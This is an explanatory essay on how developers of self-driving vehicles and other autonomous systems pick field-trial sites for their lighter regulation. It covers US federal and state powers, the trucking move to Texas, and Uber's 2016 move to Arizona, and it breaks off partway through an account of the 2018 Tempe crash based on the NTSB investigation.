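# Jurisdiction shopping for field testing of autonomous AI systems

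## What a field trial is and who has power over it

A field trial is the use of a system still under development among people, property or live services outside the developer's control, to learn how it performs. Developers of self-driving vehicles, drones, medical AI and software agents all run them. The host jurisdiction is the country, state or city where the trial takes place, and the home jurisdiction is where the developer is based or plans to sell the finished product. Rules on field trials vary considerably between jurisdictions, so a developer that chooses a site may also be choosing its regulator. Jurisdiction shopping means choosing a trial site mainly because the rules or their enforcement are lighter there. It is a form of regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging any activity so that lighter rules apply, as a shipowner does by registering a vessel under a foreign flag.

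### Where a trial begins and ends

A simulation tests the system entirely in software. A closed track adds real physical conditions, but the developer still decides who is present, and everyone there has agreed to be. A field trial begins when the developer no longer has that control. California requires autonomous vehicle testing to proceed in a fixed order. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the Department of Motor Vehicles' January draft of the testing rules, bars a manufacturer from public roads until it has tested under controlled conditions that imitate, "as closely as practicable", those the vehicle will face. On the road, the manufacturer begins with a safety driver, a person in the test vehicle who must take over when the automated system fails. It may then run driverless tests, with no one on board able to take over, though someone in a control room may still send the car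 advice. Only then can it apply for commercial deployment. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the April announcement of the final rules, sets a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

The line between testing and deployment is harder to draw. California DMV's *Express Terms* for the companion article on deployment counts a vehicle as deployed when members of the public operate it, or when the company sells it, leases it or carries people or goods for a fee outside a testing program. The final testing rules, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, let the public ride in a test vehicle if nobody pays. The legal distinction therefore depends more on payment than on how mature the technology is. A car can go from test to commercial service with no change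 to its software, and its engineers will keep changing the software in either case.

Federal practice also blurs the line between a trial and commercial service. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received permission on July 30, 2026 to operate 2,500 vehicles that do not meet the standard federal design rules. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, the permission runs for two years, under enhanced oversight. It is a commercial licence, but its cap, end date and oversight are roughly what one would expect of a trial. On the definition above, a paid ride is still part of a field trial as long as the developer is changing the system and learning from the trips, so a host that treats the first fare as the end of the trial will stop monitoring too early.

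Driver assistance is also hard to classify. California's testing rules cover levels 3 to 5 of the engineering profession's automation scale, where the system does the whole driving task for at least part of a trip. At the end of 2024, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith classified Tesla's Autopilot and "Full Self-Driving" as level 2, which a human must supervise throughout, and concluded in *Here's Where Federal Automated Driving Law Stands* that Tesla did not then operate any automated vehicles. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2024) treats Autopilot as live testing under California's program and points to fatal crashes. Smith's reading of the law is stronger. But a customer trying out unfinished level 2 software in traffic fits the plain meaning of a field trial, even though no testing permit is required.

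### Why developers need the public, and who carries the risk

The usual reason for testing on live roads is that the events that matter most are rare and hard to invent. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* lists bad weather, changing road conditions, foreign objects and erratic drivers as things simulators reproduce poorly. The developer also needs to learn how other road users react to the machine.

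If a dangerous situation turns up at random once in a million miles, a fleet that drives n miles has a 1 − e^(−n/1,000,000) chance of meeting it at least once. At 50,000 miles, California's minimum for a light vehicle, the chance is about 5%. At 500,000 miles it is 39%, and it takes three million miles to reach 95%. A developer therefore has a legitimate reason to want a place where it can drive many miles quickly. Critics cited in the same work have also raised a less legitimate reason, which is that where regulation is thin, a company may start testing on the street before it has done enough testing offline.

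Most people on that street have not agreed to take part in the trial. *Mutual Benefit* (2024), a paper on sharing vehicle data with the public, describes road testing as an experiment on anyone the cars meet. A rider can give informed consent before getting in, but nobody can collect it from every cyclist and pedestrian along the route. The paper's nearest precedent is emergency medicine, where US federal rules allow some research on patients who cannot consent, under certain conditions. *Mutual Benefit* argues that approval by public authorities meets many of the community-wide requirements in those rules, and proposes data sharing as a further, imperfect proxy for consent.

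Some of the people affected by a trial do not accept that a public body's approval is enough. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) collects comments that San Francisco residents sent to the state regulator. One resident wrote that when corporations use the city as a laboratory "we effectively become their lab rats". People who write to regulators are not a fair sample of a city, so the comments cannot show how common this view is. The weakness in relying on approval is that a public body that consents on behalf of passers-by should be accountable to them, but a developer that shops for a jurisdiction chooses which body consents.

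### Who has power over a trial

In the United States, the federal government and the states divide power over road vehicles by subject. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets safety standards for new vehicles, investigates defects and oversees recalls. According to NHTSA's *AV Policy Section II*, a fact sheet on its 2016 policy, states keep responsibility for licensing, registration, traffic law, insurance and liability. NHTSA therefore regulates a test car's brakes, and the state decides whether the car may drive on a given road with nobody at the wheel. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) found that the national strategy published in September 2026 leaves this division unchanged.

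Smith points out that no federal standard yet specifies how an automated driving system must drive. A state may not set a different standard for an aspect of performance that a federal standard already covers, but otherwise it is free to regulate or do nothing. This is why American states differ so much as hosts for field trials. Their freedom may shrink, because NHTSA is preparing the first, preliminary step towards minimum standards of driving competency. On Smith's reading, such standards could displace some state rules without a new act of Congress.

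Preemption occurs when a higher level of government removes a lower one's power to make its own rules on a matter. The federal government's position on it has shifted. In a July 2026 letter, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called for a voluntary pilot program "with preemptive authority to avoid a patchwork of State laws" (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2026). By September, the department was promising to encourage consistency among states while preserving their traditional authority over the rules of the road, according to *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026). The SELF DRIVE Act, which would override state and local bans on driverless passenger cars, had not passed by summer 2026.

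Some states already preempt city rules. A 2017 Texas law moved oversight of self-driving vehicles from the city to the state, as the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page explains. Austin's interim transport chief, Richard Mendoza, wrote in a memo quoted by The Texas Tribune that "cities in Texas cannot regulate autonomous vehicles." The practical case for such laws is that the industry could face serious obstacles if every city wrote its own rules, as a planner in north-central Texas told the Tribune. In Route Fifty's *City officials plead for more say in how AVs are deployed* (2024), city officials elsewhere complained of "handcuffs" and answered that they are the ones managing the traffic.

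California cities have little more formal say. The state's DMV issues testing and deployment permits, and its Public Utilities Commission separately regulates robotaxi service (Covington, *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment*, 2026). Since April 2026, local emergency officials have been able to order the cars out of an area during an incident, a power that is real but narrow and temporary. After traffic jams on July 4 and malfunctions in a power outage, San Francisco took its complaints about Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, past the state to the federal government (DiFeliciantonio, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, 2026). Washington, DC, by contrast, has no state above it, and its council spent the summer of 2026 considering its own permit scheme, with caps on vehicles and a tax on the miles they drive.

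A developer that moves from California to Texas for more lenient state rules still answers to the same federal regulator. In September 2026, for example, NHTSA was investigating whether Tesla's new driverless Cybercabs in Austin complied with federal vehicle standards (Bode, 2026, *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*).

Aviation works differently because national governments control airspace. A company that wants to fly delivery drones beyond the pilot's sight over a Texas suburb needs permission from the Federal Aviation Administration, and would need the same permission over Oregon. Local land-use rules may affect where the drones take off and land, but the company would have to leave the country to get a different aviation regulator.

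In medicine, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may market a diagnostic program as a medical device, and it oversees many clinical studies of unapproved ones. State boards license the doctors who read the program's output and can discipline them for bad practice. If a trial moves to another state, a different board oversees its doctors, but the FDA still regulates the device.

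AI agents fit none of these layers well. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions in software or on the internet with little human direction. Its developer may run it in one country while it fills in a form on a server in a second country and affects a person in a third, so it is not obvious which country is the host.

### How a host lets a trial in

The strictest ordinary tool is a permit, which the developer must have before it starts and which the authority can refuse, restrict or withdraw. The least strict is self-certification, in which the developer declares that it meets the conditions and the authority does not check this before the trial begins. Federal vehicle standards work this way. Zoox had certified its own vehicle as fully compliant before it obtained its exemption, and Smith observed that NHTSA seemed sceptical of Zoox's analysis.

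In practice the two mix. California issues permits, but under the January draft the manufacturer itself certifies that its safety drivers are competent and determines that the vehicle is safe enough to leave the test track. A host therefore learns little from the fact that another state has a permit system unless it also knows which statements an official checks.

An official might check a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. California now asks for one that covers topics from software to the training of remote staff. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited trial supervised by a regulator, and some sandboxes relax certain rules. The European Union has included sandboxes in its AI law. A sandbox can be stricter than the rules outside it if those rules require only self-certification.

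### A test for jurisdiction shopping

People in the field use "shopping" loosely. Axios' *States are sewing a patchwork of AV regulations* described companies in 2018 as shopping among the states for testbeds on the basis of weather and home base as well as law. *The Future of AI Is in the States*, by Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, describes a narrower practice in which firms can settle where the rules favour them and then press other places to follow. The term helps a host decide how closely to examine an applicant only if it identifies a motive.

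The test for motive is whether the developer would still choose this place if every candidate site had the home jurisdiction's rules and enforcement habits but kept its own roads, climate, wages and customers. The developer is shopping if it would instead stay at home or go elsewhere. The rules have to change at every site because, if they changed only at this one, the answer might show only that the developer would have gone to the next lenient state.

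A developer can shop for a jurisdiction without choosing the most lenient one. Drive.ai, a Silicon Valley startup, put its first shuttle vans in Texas, and its chief executive told Axios that Texas was a happy medium between heavily regulated California and lax Arizona. This was jurisdiction shopping if Drive.ai would have kept the vans in California had Texas applied California's rules.

A company that tests its cars in a desert state because rain confuses their sensors would still go there if the state had the same rules as home, so the rules don't explain its choice. But sunny states often have light regulation too. Axios found that much of the early testing took place in warm states such as Nevada, Texas, Florida and California, where driving was easier for the machines. Florida and Texas also had light rules. A California developer that cites the weather as its reason for testing in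 a desert state should be able to explain why Fresno would not be suitable.

Suppose a developer takes a program that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis to a poor country, because the disease is common there and rare at home. The developer could not find enough patients at home under any rules, so the choice of place is again justified. But the trial can still be ethics dumping, which means moving research that would be refused at home to a place with weaker protection for the people studied. This happens if the developer drops the consent forms or follow-up care that a home ethics committee would have insisted on, so that the study as actually run would have been refused at home.

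The last case is a company that announces a trial in a neighbouring state the day after its own state turns it down. The neighbour's roads and weather were the same a day earlier, when the company still preferred to stay. Only the permission has changed, so the company probably would not have moved if both states had the same rules. Uber's move to Arizona in 2016 is the best-known example. Evidence that the company had already planned to move could rebut this inference, for example a lease or mapping work in the new state that predates the refusal, and the host state can ask for those records. The host state can also offer the company the same conditions as its home state and see whether it stays.

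The test works least well when the home jurisdiction bans the trial instead of regulating it. Until April 2026 California barred automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from its roads, and many companies based there tested their heaviest trucks in states such as Texas, as the trade site Carrier Atlas reports. If Texas had had the same ban, the trials could not have happened in either state, so every company that went there would count as a shopper, including any that went for the freight routes. A fairer test would use the rules the home jurisdiction would apply if it allowed the trial. California has now written such rules, so they can be used to judge a truck developer that remains in Texas. Staying may still be weak evidence of shopping, because California's draft deployment rules would let up to 400,000 of a required 500,000 test miles come from other jurisdictions.

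## How developers choose where to test

A host that suspects jurisdiction shopping has to weigh the rules against the other things that attract developers. *How AV companies are picking their U.S. launch markets* (Toews, 2019) lists market size, street layout, regulation, climate, power supply and competition. Toews had worked on strategy at Zoox, so the list is probably close to what a company would use. It covers where to launch a service rather than where to test, but Toews expected companies to expand in their chosen cities as they moved from testing to business, so the two choices are hard to separate.

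### What a developer weighs

Delay can easily be the largest cost of testing in a strict jurisdiction, because a developer keeps paying its engineers while it waits for permission. According to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q4 2024 earnings summary*, the truck developer Aurora used $611 million of operating cash in 2024, which is about $51 million a month. Waiting for one state's permit would not idle the whole company, but if it held up a tenth of the work, each month of delay would cost about $5 million.

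Regulatory paperwork is also a burden for small companies. In *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape*, Wu and Liu (2021) describe four years of seeking permission for the vehicles of their own start-up, PerceptIn, in China, Europe, Japan and the United States. Getting from a technically ready vehicle to commercial service took at least eight months, and regulatory work used 42% of the annual budget, against an average of 13% for software companies. PerceptIn's test data from California did not count when it applied in Indiana. This is one firm's account, and the firm had an interest in simpler rules, though Wu and Liu do not argue for having none. They write that start-ups in China had no permit to apply for in 2017 and tested on highways and in rural areas, at some risk to the public, while PerceptIn kept to factories and campuses and pressed the city of Shenzhen for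 a regulated scheme.

Official fees are comparatively small. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a report for the transport department of Washington, DC, says that under the draft of California's new rules, a company pays $3,600 every two years to renew a testing permit and must show that it could pay $5 million in damages. Moving to a state with lax rules also costs money, because a developer still has to pay for most of what it takes to enter a new region. Buckley and colleagues interviewed five operators in 2024, including Uber, Volkswagen and the delivery company Nuro, and found that entering any new region requires setting up a depot with staff and power, teaching the system the local roads, training fire and police crews, and seeking support from officials and the public.

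An incident can cost a developer far more than any permit. The truck developer TuSimple was valued at $8.5 billion in 2021. A year later, one of its trucks hit a highway divider, and the company later shut its US operations, though the crash may not have been the only cause, according to ABC7 News' *Self-driving trucks transport goods on Texas freeways in expansion push*. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi subsidiary Cruise the year after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco and Cruise lost its driverless permits, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The risk of such an incident depends on the location, because a strict regulator may catch a fault before the trial starts, and an empty highway may make the same fault harmless.

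Difficult streets can also be useful for testing. Kyle Vogt, who ran Cruise, told reporters that San Francisco's traffic produced challenging situations more often, which gave engineers more to work on, Government Technology reported. If dangerous situations occur ten times as often there as on an easy road, 50,000 miles in the city provide as many of them as 500,000 miles on the easy road. Waymo began in easier surroundings (Crowe, 2021, *How Waymo handles autonomous driving in SF*). It then drove more than 2.7 million autonomous miles in San Francisco in 2021, which it called critical to training the system (Waymo, 2022).

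Developers tend to test near their engineers. Waymo has driven around its Bay Area home since 2009, according to its *Expanding our testing in San Francisco* (2021). In Aurora's testimony to Congress, Beuse named the Bay Area, Pittsburgh and Texas as the company's test areas, and Aurora has offices in all three. But a company may also open an office in a place because it is testing there.

Developers also consider the market they hope to enter. Sam Abidi, chief commercial officer of the truck developer Embark, told Trucking Dive that Houston is at the centre of freight lanes more than 600 miles long. Limits on working hours prevent a human driver from legally finishing such a trip in one day. An automated truck could, so it would be worth most on those lanes, and a trial there also serves as a sales demonstration.

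### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer can test in the strict jurisdiction where it is already based or move to a lax one. In the strict jurisdiction, the permit takes six months, each month of waiting costs $2 million, compliance costs another $1 million, and the chance of a serious incident is 2%. In the lax jurisdiction, the developer pays $3 million to relocate and starts at once, but nobody checks the system beforehand and the chance of a serious incident is 5%. An incident costs the developer $200 million in compensation, lost investment and suspended work. It costs other people a further $200 million that the developer does not pay.

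| Expected cost, $ million | Strict place | Lax place |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 12 | 0 |
| Compliance | 1 | 0 |
| Relocation | 0 | 3 |
| Developer's loss from an incident | 4 | 10 |
| **Total for the developer** | **17** | **13** |
| Other people's loss from an incident | 4 | 10 |
| **Total for society** | **21** | **23** |

The developer saves $4 million by moving, and society as a whole loses $2 million. This can happen without anyone being reckless, because the costs the developer has correctly added up include only half of the harm.

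One remedy is to make the developer bear the whole loss, through liability or insurance. Its own totals then become $21 million and $23 million, and it stays in the strict place. The strict place costs $10 million more before any incident and carries three percentage points less risk, so the developer would stay as long as an incident would cost it more than 10/0.03, or about $333 million. Liability is limited, however, because a company cannot lose more than it has. A start-up worth $50 million faces totals of $14 million and $5.5 million whatever a court might award, so it moves. Requiring proof that it could pay $5 million, the sum in California's draft, would not change its decision. Compulsory insurance for the full loss might, because an insurer that priced the risk properly would charge more for the lax place before the trial began.

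The other remedy is to halve the permit delay. Testing in the strict place then costs the developer $11 million, compared with $13 million elsewhere, so the developer stays without any change in who pays for accidents. Any wait of less than four months would be enough. This remedy also costs society less, at $15 million in total compared with $21 million for changing who pays, provided the regulator saves time by shortening queues rather than reducing checks. If the faster review raised the chance of an incident from 2% to 3%, the strict place would also cost the developer $13 million and would lose its advantage.

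This result depends heavily on the assumed 5% chance of an incident in the lax place. With the other numbers fixed, the strict place is better for society only if that chance is above 4.5%, while the developer prefers the lax place until it reaches 7%. Their interests conflict only between those figures, and a regulator will rarely know the true chance to within a percentage point. Below 4.5%, moving to the lax place is a gain overall, but it shifts risk from the strict place's residents to the people on the lax place's roads.

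The example leaves out data, engineers and customers. If they made staying worth more than $4 million to the developer, it would stay under the original rules. A strict jurisdiction can therefore keep its developers without changing its rules if it has something else they want.

### Why truck developers went to Texas

The argument that developers seek the weakest oversight rests largely on heavy trucks, which California used to bar. FreightWaves' *Why does California lag in autonomous freight commercialization testing?* quotes Ariel Wolf, counsel to the industry's association, on why the ban lasted so long. Wolf said the state decided around 2014 to deal with cars first and trucks later, and nearly eight years on it had still not dealt with trucks.

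Texas passed its autonomous vehicle law in 2017. The law firm Foley & Lardner says Kodiak, a California truck developer, opened an office in Dallas because of the difference between Texas and California law. By 2023 Kodiak was carrying Ikea furniture seven days a week from a distribution centre in Baytown to a store in Frisco, and Gatik was running smaller trucks for Kroger and Sam's Club, according to Axios' *How Dallas became the proving ground for autonomous trucks* (2023). Jalopnik's *Autonomous Truck Companies Are Leaving California For Texas* described Kodiak, Gatik and Aurora as having "fled" California, which is too strong for Aurora because it is based in Pittsburgh, according to Axios' *Driverless 18-wheelers coming to Dallas* (2024).

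People in Texas and in the industry have said that the state's light rules mattered to developers. *Self-Driving Trucks Are Ready to Do Business in Texas* (2019) lists the state's attractions as its weather, freight, 3,200 miles of interstate and, "above all", its regulations. Allan Rutter, a freight analyst at Texas A&M, praised the state to Trucking Dive as a "barrier-free environment". Katie Stevens, who led state and local policy at Nuro, said in Governing's *Regulatory Landscapes Determine Paths for AV Futures* that Texas offered explicit authorization and a path to commercial service that some states lacked.

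These statements may overstate the law's influence. Officials like to credit their own state's laws, and a company's policy chief who praises Texas is also sending a message to other legislatures. Stevens also cited Houston's flat ground, sprawling road network and varied customer base as reasons for choosing the city. Stevens praised explicit permission first, which a state with no law on the subject cannot offer, even though its rules are lighter than those in Texas.

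The larger difficulty is the ban, because a developer's choice of a legal trial over an illegal one is poor evidence of how it would choose between lenient and strict permit rules. Legality also can't explain why so many companies settled on the same state. Chris Urmson, who runs Aurora, told investors on the results call for the end of 2024 that existing law allowed autonomous trucks in the vast majority of states. Companies must have had another reason to choose Texas, most likely freight, with 2.2 billion tons moving through the state in 2016.

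Weather probably mattered less than people assume. Most truck developers planned to start in the south because of its milder winters, according to Carrier Management (2024). But Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* reports that bad weather constrained its driverless runs in Texas roughly 40% of the time in 2025. Torc, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, was still doing most of its testing in New Mexico rather than Texas in 2023.

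Texas has since become somewhat stricter. A law that took effect in September 2025 introduced a permit for driverless vehicles, and commercial operators had to start obtaining authorization in 2026. Mogg (2026), in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*, found Aurora, Kodiak, Bot Auto and Waabi all running there in October 2026, with Aurora aiming for 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. The permit did not drive these companies out, but the Texas requirements are brief, so this is little evidence of how companies would respond to demanding ones. California opened its roads to heavy autonomous trucks in April 2026, and should soon provide a better test as it becomes clear which companies return.

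### Why so much testing stayed in California

Developers do not simply test where oversight is weakest, or many would be in Wyoming. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of nine states and Washington, DC, as of January 2026. Wyoming does not regulate the vehicles and only encourages operators to notify the state in advance. Georgia and North Carolina require registration, insurance and compliance with ordinary law. Arizona and Washington state also require self-certification, a plan for dealing with police, and crash reporting. California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia require a permit, and California's programme is the most elaborate.

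Yet much of the testing happens in California. According to the California State Assembly's hearing paper, 36 companies have permits to test with a safety driver. Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025, 4.2 million of them driverless. Since federal crash reporting began in 2021, companies have reported 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona, 237 in Texas and fewer than 100 in every other state.

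The crash counts show roughly where the vehicles run, but they should not be read as a safety ranking. Buckley and colleagues point out that the federal data are not adjusted for distance driven. The data also mix trials with commercial service, and Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Still, companies must report crashes under the same federal order in every state. California has long required them to report test miles every year as well, but Ahsan and colleagues list no comparable duty in Arizona or Texas, so there is no Texas figure to compare with the 9 million.

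Testing in California may still be consistent with the claim that developers seek the weakest oversight, because the state's rules arguably place little burden on a company that keeps a safety driver in the car. The Regulatory Review's *State Regulation Fosters Autonomous Vehicle Development* describes most state and local governments, including California's, as giving broad permission and limited oversight. The rules are more burdensome for driverless cars. Only six companies have received a California permit to test without a driver, and three have received a permit to deploy without one. This fits a 2018 Axios report that Waymo, Uber and Cruise tested in their home states while others went to Arizona and Florida, where it was easier to test and to offer rides. Toews attributes Waymo's choice of Phoenix and Ford's choice of Miami to lax rules, sunshine and a large population. A developer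 may well do its early testing at home, then look for lighter rules when it wants to remove the driver.

The number of companies with safety-driver permits has also fallen, from a peak of 58. Some of the decline may be due to developers leaving for places where testing is easier, and Pony.ai did move its operations from the state to China. But many companies have left the industry altogether, and the permit count doesn't distinguish companies that moved from those that closed.

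Toews thought Zoox and Cruise committed to San Francisco, despite its difficult streets and demanding rules, in good part because of its standing as the capital of the technology industry. Washington, DC requires a safety driver, and operators told Buckley and colleagues that it is an awkward place to run a service, with few sites for a depot. They wanted to be there anyway because members of Congress would see the cars.

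Lenient rules may not attract many developers to a place that lacks other advantages. After Uber's automated truck delivered a load of beer in Colorado, the state's transport chief hoped such test drives would show companies that they were welcome there. The German Marshall Fund's *How Not To Prepare For the Self-Driving Revolution* doubted that any company would relocate because of a one-off event to a state without a significant car industry or a supply of graduates from a leading research programme.

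William Peduto, as mayor of Pittsburgh, reportedly said that companies choosing a test site want clear rules and local officials with experience of such trials. Pittsburgh already had years of that experience, thanks to Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. Peduto had an interest in promoting his city, however, and The Regulatory Review adds that Pennsylvania asked for little beyond a safety self-assessment that most companies were already writing. Because Pittsburgh's rules were both clear and light, its success doesn't show which quality mattered.

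Interviews with operators offer limited evidence of how developers choose. The operators described regulatory stability as "of crucial importance" in both regulated California and lightly regulated Texas. A company invests heavily in a new region and cannot recover the money if the rules become unfavorable. But the operators also found a region much more attractive if it had strong demand and fewer operating and reporting requirements. I think developers want permission first and predictability close behind, and prefer lighter rules when two places are otherwise alike, which is seldom the case.

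### What a statistical study would have to separate

No statistical study appears to have measured how much state rules affect where developers test. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute (2015) found "insufficient data" to determine how legislation affected the industry, when only four states and the District of Columbia had passed any. Mallinson and colleagues still listed the effect of licensing and liability rules on the use of autonomous vehicles among the questions for future research. The closest studies examine why places adopt such laws. Alnajjar, Ozbay and Iftekhar (2023) followed 29 urban areas from 2011 to 2018 to see which characteristics, such as congestion and miles travelled, made a place more likely to adopt one. *Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy* examines how the laws spread among the states, including the influence of private industry.

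Anyone attempting the missing study of whether friendly laws attract companies would first have to account for the industry's influence on those laws. Darran Anderson of the Texas transport department told Trucking Dive that the legislature wrote its 2017 law because it recognised the development already under way. If companies arrive before a friendly law passes, a simple comparison will make it look as if the law drew them. A researcher would need to know how much testing each state had before its law changed, and whether testing was already growing.

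Researchers also need a measure of testing that does not depend on the rules under study. Lax states often don't publish the permits and miles that strict states do, so a count of public records would overstate how much of the testing happens in strict states. Federal crash reports cover every state, but their number depends on how dangerous the roads are as well as on how many miles are driven. The companies' own fleet logs would be the best source, with safety-driver, driverless and commercial miles recorded separately.

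Bans, slow permits, heavy reporting duties and the absence of rules would also need separate measures. So would enforcement, since two states with the same statute may enforce it differently. A single strictness score would combine California's old truck ban with its car permits, which would make the truck developers' departure look like evidence about permits.

Comparing two states can overstate a law's effect when trials move between them. If a Texas law moves one trial from California to Texas, the gap between the states grows by two, so a study that used California as the comparison would credit the law with two trials when it had moved one and created none. It would be better to study each developer's choice among all the sites open to it. In a standard model of such choices, every site gets a score V, a weighted sum of its permit delay, other rules, weather, market and distance from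 the developer's headquarters, with the weights estimated from developers' past choices. The probability that the developer picks site j is exp(V_j) divided by the sum of exp(V_k) over all the candidate sites k. Dividing the weight on a month of delay by the weight on a mile of distance would give the number of miles a developer will go to save a month, which is roughly what a host wants to know.

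Such a study could use two recent changes in the law. The Texas permit applies to driverless vehicles but not to tests with a safety driver, so a fall in driverless miles there while other miles held steady would suggest that the permit was the cause. In California, the April 2026 rules opened the roads to heavy autonomous trucks and imposed new duties on cars. If the trucks return, the end of the ban will be part of the reason. A researcher would have to compare them with trucks that stayed in Texas for the freight, and would probably need several years of data from a fairly small number of companies.

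## Uber's move to Arizona and the death in Tempe

Unlike the heavy-truck developers who went to Texas, Uber could have tested legally in California by applying for a permit. It chose not to, and moved its self-driving cars to Arizona in December 2016. That makes its move better evidence of jurisdiction shopping than theirs. One of Uber's cars later killed a pedestrian in Tempe, and the federal investigation produced an unusually detailed record of how the company ran its trial.

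### Eight days in San Francisco

On December 14, 2016, Uber put self-driving cars into passenger service in San Francisco without a testing permit, arguing that they did not need one because they were not truly driverless. Within days, a camera filmed one running a red light, and a bicycle group was angry that Uber had knowingly released cars that made right turns in a way that was dangerous to cyclists. The Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber closed the service on December 21. Quartz reported that Uber sent the cars to Arizona by truck the next morning. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, said that day, "California may not want you, but we do."

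The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) listed "no special permits or licensing required" as part of the state's appeal. The climate, which the statement also mentioned, explains little because California's weather is mild too, as Smart Cities Dive pointed out.

Uber left San Francisco only after California had stopped its testing there, which suggests that the company moved because of the rules. It might eventually have tested in Arizona under any rules, since it had been working with the University of Arizona on mapping and optics since August 2015. But in the blog post announcing the San Francisco launch, its head of autonomous technology, Anthony Levandowski, had already praised Arizona as a leader among places that understood how complex rules could slow innovation. Uber's interest in Arizona probably had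 several causes, but it moved when it did because California had stopped its testing.

California had not judged the cars unsafe or rejected an application. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations, reported that the state had approved 62 permits for tests with a safety driver by January 2019. The figure appears in its crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). By March 2018 Uber was testing in San Francisco again, presumably with the permit it had earlier refused to seek. Uber could therefore probably have met the standard it avoided in 2016.

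### What Arizona required

On August 25, 2015, Ducey signed Executive Order 2015-09, which directed state agencies to support the testing and operation of self-driving vehicles on public roads. An employee, contractor or other authorised person with a driving licence had to monitor and operate the vehicle, according to the Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. That person could be inside the car or elsewhere, the NTSB found, and the order did not tell the transport department to ask developers for applications. The department could add rules "necessary to support" the vehicles, so it had some power to require more.

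The order also created a Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee, which met only twice. It first met in August 2016, almost a year after the order, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Self-Driving Vehicles Oversight Committee to hold its first meeting* (2016). IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that a committee representative told investigators the committee had decided that many other states' laws stifled innovation without making testing much safer, and that it need not act while companies obeyed the order and existing law. Investigators also learned that neither the committee nor the state's transport and public safety departments had collected information from companies to monitor their safety. The committee may have been right about other states' laws, but without that information it could not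 tell whether Arizona's approach was working.

Ducey signed a second order, 2018-04, on March 1, 2018, 17 days before the crash. It required any developer testing with nobody on board to state in writing that the vehicle met federal standards or had an exemption, could bring itself to a reasonably safe state if the system failed, and met the registration, licensing and insurance rules. The statement was due within 60 days of the start of testing, and the transport department had no process for verifying it. The Arizona Daily Star reported that a company could receive a traffic citation for a car with nobody at the wheel, and according to the Department of Energy, the state could suspend or revoke a company's permission if it broke the law.

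The order required only that tests with a person on board comply with existing law. Uber always had someone in the car, so it submitted nothing to the state before or during its testing in Tempe. Arizona was in effect relying on the safety driver, but had no rule on how a company should train or supervise one.

### The crash

Uber kept 40 test cars and employed 254 safety drivers in Tempe. On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of the cars, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct the last six seconds before the crash.

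| Seconds before impact | Speed, mph | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, classifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 | The system classifies her as a bicycle and predicts that it will not enter the car's path |
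| 1.5 | 44 | The system sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | The system sees a bicycle fully in its path, and a one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | 41 | The suppression ends, an alarm sounds, and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | The safety driver takes the steering wheel |

The system had more than five seconds of data on Herzberg, but whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. The system could also assign an object a likely goal, such as travelling along a lane, but it had no such goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

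Uber had designed the suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The system delayed such maneuvers for one second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over, but it did not alert the driver when that second began. If a collision was still unavoidable afterwards, the system would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

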